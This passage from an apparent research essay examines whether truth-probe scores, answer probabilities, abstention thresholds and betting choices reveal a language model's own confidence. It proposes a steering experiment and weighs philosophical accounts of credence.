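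### Does abstention follow a stated threshold?

In the fourth phase of their study, Kumaran and colleagues told the models to judge privately how likely they were to be correct, and to abstain if that probability was below a threshold, which varied from 0% to 100%. All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, and the answer probability from the first phase still helped to predict which questions they would answer.

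The amounts fit less well. If a model is 80% confident and follows the instruction, it should switch from answering to abstaining at a threshold of 80%. When the recalibrated answer probability was 80%, the models were equally likely to do either at these thresholds:

| Model | Threshold |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek 671B | 76% |
| Qwen 80B | 67% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 46% |

For GPT-4o, the fitted relation is

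threshold = 1.80 × answer probability − 97.6,

with both in percent. At an answer probability of 60%, it therefore switches at a threshold of only about 10%.

An observer can sensibly act on the recalibrated 0.8, but GPT-4o acts as if its confidence were 0.46. It may really be that unsure, or it may be 80% confident and apply the rule too cautiously. DeepSeek comes much closer to using the observer's number as its own.

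Gemma's behaviour also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. With the prompt used for the other models, it abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another language model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt, and chose the one that made Gemma abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found that smaller models were much less sensitive to thresholds. The main experiments used 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the prompt stated the quiz rule with t points for abstaining. When t was 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91%. But with that line, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by only 0.8 percentage points. Without the line,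 the higher threshold made the models abstain slightly less.

Some decisions fit no fixed degree of confidence. A model that declines a question when abstaining earns 0.5 should have a confidence of at most 0.5 in its answer, so it shouldn't give that answer when abstaining earns 0.75. Such reversals occurred on 13.5% of questions on average and on 40% for one model. Moon notes that random variation could add reversals and that the stated threshold could change the model's beliefs.

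A flat rate of abstention doesn't prove that a model has no confidence, because its confidence could be below 0.5 on nearly every question. Failing to follow the threshold doesn't prove it either, because a model that can't apply the rule to a number in its prompt would probably also fail with a number in its activations. Moon showed the models their own answers, told them the probability that each was correct, and asked whether to give that answer. They averaged 0.037 on a scale from 0, for ignoring the threshold, to 1, for following the rule strictly.

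Success with a supplied number didn't carry over to the models' own answers, either. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 on the same scale, but its abstentions rose by only 3.4 percentage points from the lowest threshold to the highest. The use condition therefore has to hold across tasks.

An observer could still act on a number that the models didn't use. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was correct, took the probability of "yes" and recalibrated it on labelled answers. A rule that gave the answer only when this number exceeded 0.5 answered 46% of questions and got 71% of those right. When the models themselves decided whether to answer, with the added line, they answered 7%. The observer's rule earned more points, although Moon had fitted the recalibration to the same set of questions. When Moon fitted it to one set and used it on a more difficult set, the rule could do worse than always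 abstaining.

### Fitting one score to truth and another to choices

None of these studies both compares a truth probe with a measure of graded confidence taken from the model's choices and steers along the two. An experiment could do this as follows.

The observer fits the first score in the usual way, to truth labels. Call it the truth score. For the second, she offers the model bets at many prices, where a price of t means paying $100 × t for a bet that pays $100 if a claim is true. She then looks for a score u, calculated from the same activations h, that predicts which bets the model accepts:

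u = 1 / (1 + exp(−(v·h + d))),

log-odds of accepting = k × (log-odds of u − log-odds of t).

Here v and d correspond to w and b in a truth probe, and k measures how sharply the model responds to the price. She fits all three to the model's choices without using any truth labels. The choice score, u, is the price at which the model is as likely to accept as to refuse, so the prices fix its scale. Moon's models were insensitive to thresholds, which suggests that k might be near 0. If it is, the choices don't support any particular number.

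A model that simply likes accepting bets would get a choice score that is too high. The observer can correct for this by also offering bets against each claim. Suppose k is 1, the price is 0.5 and the model has a confidence of 0.8. Two different steering vectors could both lower its chance of accepting the bet on the claim to 0.60:

| | Accepts a bet on the claim | Accepts a bet against the claim |
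|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Steering lowers confidence | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Steering makes the model more cautious | 0.60 | 0.09 |

Lower confidence in a claim makes a bet against it more attractive, while caution makes every bet less attractive. The second column would therefore distinguish these two explanations, which the abstention experiment on Gemma leaves open.

Next, she compares the two scores on claims that the model repeatedly gets wrong and that she kept out of both training sets. Suppose the model keeps answering that the composer was born in Prague, and that claim gets a truth score of 0.2 and a choice score of 0.9. She observes the model in tasks she didn't use for fitting. For example, she checks whether it hedges in an essay about the composer or looks up the birthplace before booking a tour.

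Finally, she steers along each direction after removing what it shares with the other. For the truth direction w, this means using

w − ((w·v) / (v·v)) × v,

which leaves the choice score unchanged at the layer where she makes the change. She tries several strengths, and for each she works out in advance how far the prices the model accepts should move. Since logistic weights aren't always the best steering directions, she should repeat the test with the difference between average activations, which Marks and Tegmark found to have a stronger effect on the model's output.

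A steering experiment also needs random directions of the same length for comparison. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) compared steering along a direction for ambiguity with steering along 20 random ones. The ambiguity direction improved calibration more than most of the random directions in some settings, but not consistently across datasets and ways of asking for confidence.

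| Result | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| On mistakes, new choices follow the choice score, and the truth direction has no more effect than random ones | The observer's reading of the truth score |
| On mistakes, new choices follow the truth score, and the truth direction moves bets on and against a claim by the predicted amounts | The model's reading of the truth score |
| The truth direction changes "true" and "false" labels but not the bets | The model uses a truth signal, but not as a degree of confidence |
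| Both directions change the bets | The model draws on both signals, so the truth score is at most part of its confidence |

The existing evidence tends to support the first and last rows. The correctness probe on Gemma didn't help predict abstentions. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* steered along two directions, and both changed abstentions. But neither study fitted a score to bets at different prices, and the direction for answer probability isn't the direction of a truth probe.

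The first row also depends partly on a failure to find an effect, which can have several causes. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), two probes from the same layer predicted two behavioural traits almost equally well. Steering along the direction for eagerness to use tools worked as intended, but steering along the direction for attitude to risk only suppressed behaviour. The paper concludes that the risk direction correlates with cautious or bold behaviour but doesn't cause it.

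A single vector may also be a poor summary of how the model represents a trait. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering works less well when the examples used to build a vector point in different directions. The choice of tokens and layers matters too. Tsvilodub and colleagues could not change the recommendations by altering one token in one layer, and succeeded only when they altered 33 tokens across eight layers. An observer who finds that steering along the truth direction has no effect should therefore first show that steering along the choice direction, with the same method, tokens and layers, changes the model's bets.

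## If observers ascribe every credence, does the distinction survive?

The tests described so far assume that a language model's confidence differs from an observer's opinion about it. Some philosophers reject this assumption even for people. They hold that an agent's credences are whatever degrees of confidence make the best sense of its behavior, so every credence is ascribed by an observer. If they are right, interpreting a probe score as the observer's probability may seem the same as interpreting it as the model's own confidence.

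### Behaviourist and interpretive accounts

The simplest account, which de Finetti once gave, defines a credence as a betting rate and nothing more. *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference* (Rabinowicz and Eriksson, 2014) defines this rate as the price at which an agent would either buy or sell a bet, divided by the prize. But offering a bet can interfere with the belief it is meant to measure. This applies to language models too, since the offer becomes part of the prompt and changes the activations.

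Behaviourists can also use an agent's preferences in general to ascribe credences. The statistician Leonard Savage proved that if these preferences satisfy certain axioms, such as transitivity, we can represent the agent as maximising expected utility with exactly one set of credences. On the behaviourist view, as Keeling and Street describe it, credences are formal constructs that we derive from choices, whereas mentalists hold that they are psychologically real states that help cause the choices.

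Interpretationism sets a weaker requirement than Savage's axioms. Smolin and Wilder quote a formulation by Goldstein and Lederman, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) consider this approach for language models in *Bibliotechnism, the Novel Reference Problem, and the Attitudes of LLMs*. They point out that models sometimes use new names for new things, which would be easy to explain if the models had beliefs, desires and intentions.

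Someone who takes a probe score to be the model's own confidence can use these accounts to object to the whole distinction. If observers ascribe every credence, it seems unfair to deny that the score is the model's credence just because an observer produced it.

### One patient, two estimates

Even if an observer produces both numbers, she has to check her estimate of the model's credence against the model's behavior and her estimate of the truth against the facts.

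Suppose a model reads a patient's record, without laboratory results, and the observer offers it bets that the patient has kidney disease. The model wins r points if the patient is ill and loses 1 point otherwise, so it should accept if its confidence is above 1 / (r + 1). Smolin and Wilder offered bets like this with r set to 2, 4, 9 and 19, giving thresholds of 0.33, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. If the model accepts at 4, 9 and 19 but refuses at 2, its choices fit a confidence between 0.20 and 0.33, and the observer might estimate 0.25. She also has a truth probe that gives this patient a score of 0.10, because 10% of the labelled patients with that score were ill.

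She then sees a laboratory result, which the model is not given, showing that the patient's kidneys are healthy. Later she repeats the bets and finds that the model usually refuses at 4 points as well.

| The observer's evidence | Her estimate of the model's credence | Her probability that the patient is ill |
|---|---|---|
| First bets and probe score | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Laboratory result added | 0.25 | 0.01 |
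| Repeated bets added | 0.15 | 0.01 |

An interpretationist can accept every number in the table. The laboratory result gives the observer no reason to reinterpret the model, which would go on betting as before. The distinction therefore doesn't depend on a hidden number inside the model. (The principle of charity does make truth relevant to interpretation, but it only requires the model's beliefs to be mostly true, which leaves room for a mistake about this patient.)

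The objection weakens one argument against reading the scores as the model's own confidence, namely that the observer fitted the probe to truth labels. For an interpretationist, the scores would be good ascriptions of credence if they predicted the model's bets, answers and hedges better than any other numbers, even if no single state in the activations corresponded to them. But calibration would not show this, because it compares the scores with outcomes, not with the model's behavior.

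The model's behavior may not determine a single credence either. Its refusal of a bet may reflect a low credence or an aversion to betting. Smolin and Wilder gave models the same decision in three forms: as a probability threshold, as penalties for the two kinds of error, and as a bet. Weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to act when the decision was a bet, which Smolin and Wilder note could be rational given risk aversion. These differences were largely absent in the strongest models, so an interpretationist can ascribe more definite credences to them.

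### What do researchers mean by a model's confidence?

Keeling and Street claim that researchers mean it literally when they ascribe credences to language models. They also claim that it is plausible but unsettled that the models have credences, and that current techniques may fail to track them even if they exist.

They support a literal reading by considering two ways talk of confidence might be shorthand. It might refer only to next-token probabilities, but researchers ascribe confidence in all kinds of claims, not just about which token comes next. Or it might refer to useful probabilities that can be extracted from a model, whatever the model's state of mind. But many of the researchers say they want honest models, and they worry that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person. This worry only makes sense if the model's own confidence is more than a calibrated number.

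Keeling and Street also argue that researchers mean credences in the mentalist sense. A behaviourist would look for consistent choices, whereas the researchers they discuss rely on reported confidence and on how often a model repeats an answer. These researchers also hope that a model's confidence will give insight into how it processes a question, which a summary of its choices could not do. If this is right, behaviourists who raise the objection are defending a claim that most of these researchers are not making.

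In their view, the best case for such credences is that credences might explain what models can do. A model that finds its way through a simulated building and then describes the layout may have degrees of confidence about where things are, or it may succeed by using statistical patterns in language. Truth probes add some support by showing that the model's activations contain information about truth. However, a probe would also work if the model had desires whose strength happened to correlate with truth. Even a belief-like state might record only "true" or "false", without a degree of confidence.

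### Three techniques and the doubts about them

Keeling and Street distinguish three main ways of measuring a model's credence. A researcher can ask the model how confident it is, count how often it gives the same answer in repeated trials, or read the probability of an answer such as "True" from its output distribution.

Their doubt about asking is that the report varies from one run to the next, so chance decides which number the researcher sees.

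Repeating the question deals with this problem but introduces another. The frequencies depend on the temperature, the number that divides the model's output scores, which the user can set. Suppose the only possible answers are "Yes", with an output score of 2, and "No", with a score of 0:

| Temperature | Share of "Yes" answers |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98% |
| 1 | 88% |
| 2 | 73% |

The user can also restrict sampling to the smallest set of tokens whose total probability exceeds some limit. With a limit of 0.8 and a temperature of 1, this model would say "Yes" every time. But these settings don't change the model's weights, where Keeling and Street think its credences would be encoded if it had any. They suggest using the temperature from training, usually 1, and sampling from the full distribution. That would remove the distortion, but they still see no established mechanism that would make an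 answer's frequency reliably indicate the model's credence.

Output probabilities don't require sampling, but they are probabilities of tokens, not of propositions. Researchers would need a rule for converting one to the other, and Keeling and Street reject each rule they consider.

They set truth probes aside as a fourth, exploratory technique, but the argument about temperature applies to probes as well. The observer's choice of population changes a probe's score without changing the model, much as the choice of temperature changes the frequency of "Yes". Probes also have no counterpart to the training temperature that would make one population the right one for measuring the model's confidence.

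### Asking the model yes or no

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, defend a rule of the kind that Keeling and Street reject. It needs no probe and no truth labels. They ask "Is it the case that p?" and look at the probabilities of the possible answers. Suppose p is the claim that a certain composer was born in Prague:

| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
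| "Yes" | 0.60 |
| Other ways of agreeing, such as "Indeed" | 0.12 |
| "No" | 0.08 |
| Other ways of disagreeing, such as "Never" | 0.02 |
| Anything else | 0.18 |

The probability of "Yes" alone, 0.60, would be too low because it leaves out the other ways of agreeing. Adding them gives 0.72. This is still too low, because some of the remaining probability belongs to evasions that have nothing to do with the model's belief, such as a refusal to discuss the topic. Hofweber and colleagues therefore divide the probability of agreeing by the probability of either agreeing or disagreeing:

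credence in p = 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.10) = 0.88.

For practical purposes, they suggest that it may be enough to use the two main answers:

P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)) = 0.60 / 0.68 = 0.88.

The proposal has one advantage over a truth probe, since its formula can ascribe a confident mistake to the model. If the composer was born in Vienna, the formula still gives 0.88, whereas an observer improving her truth probe would try to bring the probe's score down to 0. The formula can't detect a lie, and Hofweber and colleagues limit it to "revealed belief", the belief shown in the model's answers to questions.

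Keeling and Street's objection about "probably" applies to this formula, which ignores such answers. Suppose a model gives "probably" a probability of 0.50, "Yes" 0.30 and "No" 0.10. The formula gives a credence of 0.30 / 0.40, or 0.75, without counting the most likely answer. Hofweber and colleagues exclude answers that comment on the speaker's own certainty so that they can test whether those comments fit the credence. A model that says "I am certain" should have a credence close to 1, but nobody could check this independently if the comment had helped to determine the credence.

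The objection that wording matters is harder to answer. Suppose that when asked "Is it true that the composer was born in Prague?", the model assigns "Yes" a probability of 0.45 and "No" 0.20. The formula now gives 0.69 instead of 0.88. Either the model has a different credence for each wording, or one wording is better than the other for no clear reason. A researcher could average over many wordings, but Keeling and Street would want an independent reason to think the average tracks the model's credence.

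Negation raises a similar question. The formula doesn't require a model's credences in p and not-p to add up to 1, and Hofweber and colleagues say that when they don't, this counts against the model's rationality, not against their account. But the incoherence that Li, He and Li found in Qwen's answer probabilities seemed to come partly from how the questions were asked, so some of it may not be the model's own.

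### A confident answer from an unsure model

The position paper *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) argues against using token probabilities as probabilities of events in the world. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. Someone who wants to predict as many tosses correctly as possible should always say "heads", which will be right 60% of the time. If she instead said "heads" on a randomly chosen 60% of tosses, she would be right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time.

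A model trained to give correct answers is in the same position. If it is 60% confident that the composer was born in Prague, its best policy is to answer "Yes" every time. The yes/no formula would then give 1, as it would if the model were 95% confident.

Wagner and Abend show that the probability of an agent's answer matches the probability of the event if the agent's belief about the event is correct and the agent chooses each answer with the probability it assigns to that answer being right. Hofweber and colleagues don't need the first condition because they want to measure the model's belief, whether or not it is correct. But their formula requires something like the second, which an agent that wants to be right has no reason to meet.

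The problem may be worst for the models the proposal is meant to cover. Hofweber and colleagues think that training for truthfulness can give a model beliefs. But according to Wagner and Abend, training that rewards single answers favours putting all the probability on the best one, although developers usually limit how far the model can move from its earlier distribution. So the training that makes it reasonable to speak of a model's credences may also push its answer probabilities away from those credences.

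The answer probabilities still carry some information about confidence, since they helped Kumaran and colleagues predict abstentions. But GPT-4o's probabilities predicted abstentions better after recalibration on labelled answers. The yes/no formula includes no such correction, and adding one would require truth labels again.

Wagner and Abend recommend asking the model for the probability itself. A model that is 60% confident and aims to be accurate should report 60%. They admit that such reports are often poorly calibrated but see this as a limitation of the model that better training could remove. Smolin and Wilder's results support asking, at least for the best models. For those, a single stated probability predicted a model's other outputs over 90% as well as all the remaining outputs together did.

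The argument also bears on the comparison of probes and answers in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Wagner and Abend criticise Liu and colleagues for assuming that a model's answer probability should ideally match its chance of being correct. If the answer probability isn't supposed to match that chance, a gap between it and a calibrated probe score is not evidence that the model has a better confidence and misreports it.

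### Are credences beliefs about probability?

Philosophers also disagree about what a person's credence is. In *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, Lennertz (2025) distinguishes three views, on which credences are basic states of mind, thoughts about probability, or theoretical posits that help to explain behaviour. He defends the view that they are thoughts about probability. On this view, a traveller with a credence of 0.6 that the museum is open thinks that her evidence makes this 60% probable.

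On this view, the model's credence and the observer's posterior would both concern how strongly some evidence supports a claim, which would seem to bring them closer. They can still be far apart, as the best-known objection to the view shows. In that objection, Amy knows that her package has arrived if and only if the last digit of the prime number 2^82,589,933 − 1 is 1 or 3. She knows that the digit must be 1, 3, 7 or 9 but hasn't worked it out, so her credence that the package has arrived is 0.5. She also knows that her evidence settles the question, because the digit follows from what she knows. She therefore believes that the probability on her evidence is either 0 or 1, not 0.5.

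(It is 1. The last digits of powers of 2 run 2, 4, 8, 6 and then repeat, and 82,589,933 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. The power therefore ends in 2 and the prime in 1.)

Lennertz replies that Amy *accepts* a probability of 0.5 without believing it. Similarly, someone working out where a water balloon will land may rely on Newton's laws while believing Einstein's instead. Acceptance guides a particular decision, such as whether Amy should ask a neighbour to look for the package. Lennertz leaves open whether an acceptance is itself a credence or only has similar effects on action.

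A language model can be in Amy's position. As explained earlier, for a statement with a fixed truth value, the ideal score given the model's full activations is almost always 0 or 1. The model may still be unsure because it hasn't worked out what its information implies. Even if its credence were a belief about how strongly its evidence supports a claim, that belief could be wrong, and the observer's posterior would not reveal what the model believed.

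### What if the model has no credences?

Hofweber and colleagues give one reason to think that some models have no credences. Tracks in the snow carry information about animals, but the snow doesn't know which animals have passed. A state can also represent the world without being a belief. If someone who isn't a chef imagines being one, her imagining isn't defective, but a belief that she is a chef would be, because beliefs are supposed to be true.

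In their view, the internal states of a model trained only to predict text are supposed to help it match the text. If a simple but false picture of the world did that best, the picture would be doing its job. They conclude that such models generally have no beliefs, even if they represent the world. Models that developers train further to be truthful may have them, as may models connected to the world through a camera. (Whether the purpose of training can settle what a state is remains open to dispute. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that human raters reward what they take to be true, which may not be close enough to truth.)

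GPT-2 XL and GPT-J were trained only to predict text, so on this argument they probably had no beliefs. Yet Liu and colleagues fitted truth probes to both, and GPT-J's probes were well calibrated on all three datasets. If the argument is right, these are real examples of calibrated probe scores for models without credences. An observer could still use a score of 0.8 as her own probability. But calling any score the model's confidence would be a mistake, even with a better probe or further calibration. The yes/no formula would also give a number for these models, so its output doesn't show that a credence exists.

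An interpretationist would judge whether a model has credences by looking at its behaviour. If no number between 0 and 1 predicted its decisions well, it would have no credences worth ascribing. Smolin and Wilder conclude that this may be true of early language models but not of highly capable ones. They accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look at both internal representations and dispositions to act, but a successful truth probe is at most evidence about the representations.

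### What if several quantities share the role?

A model might instead have separate quantities that govern its stated confidence, its abstentions and its bets. The abstention studies make this a serious possibility, because stated confidence and answer probability each improved the prediction of abstention. Suppose that for one claim the quantities are 0.9 for stated confidence, 0.6 for abstention and 0.75 for bets, and a truth probe gives 0.75. The probe's score equals the quantity that governs bets, but an observer who called it "the model's confidence" would expect the wrong decisions about abstaining. She would have to specify which task she meant and test the score in that task.

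Lennertz's notion of acceptance suggests such a model needn't be defective. People accept different things for different purposes, and if acceptances of probabilities are credences, an agent could reasonably act on 0.6 in one setting and 0.75 in another. We would then need to specify the context when asking what the agent's credence is.

Smolin and Wilder's results provide some evidence against this possibility. When they allowed each case two hidden numbers instead of one, their predictions did not detectably improve. Their main analysis, however, fits a separate threshold for each kind of decision. A model that outputs 0.4 but refuses a bet worth taking at any probability above 0.33 still fits, as long as its threshold for such bets is consistent. A good fit with one hidden number can therefore show that the outputs rank the cases in the same order, but not that they express the same degree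 of confidence.

In a stricter test, Smolin and Wilder used the same fitted parameters for all three forms of the decision, then predicted a form they had left out of the fitting. The predictions remained accurate for the most capable models. This is better evidence for one degree of confidence, although every task was a single question about a single event.

Confidence may also vary between runs of the same model. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each case five times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. Typically, about half of the variation in the answers on a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. If one run ends at 0.3 and another at 0.7, an interpretationist can ascribe a different credence to each, but a probe fitted to truth would have the same target label in both.
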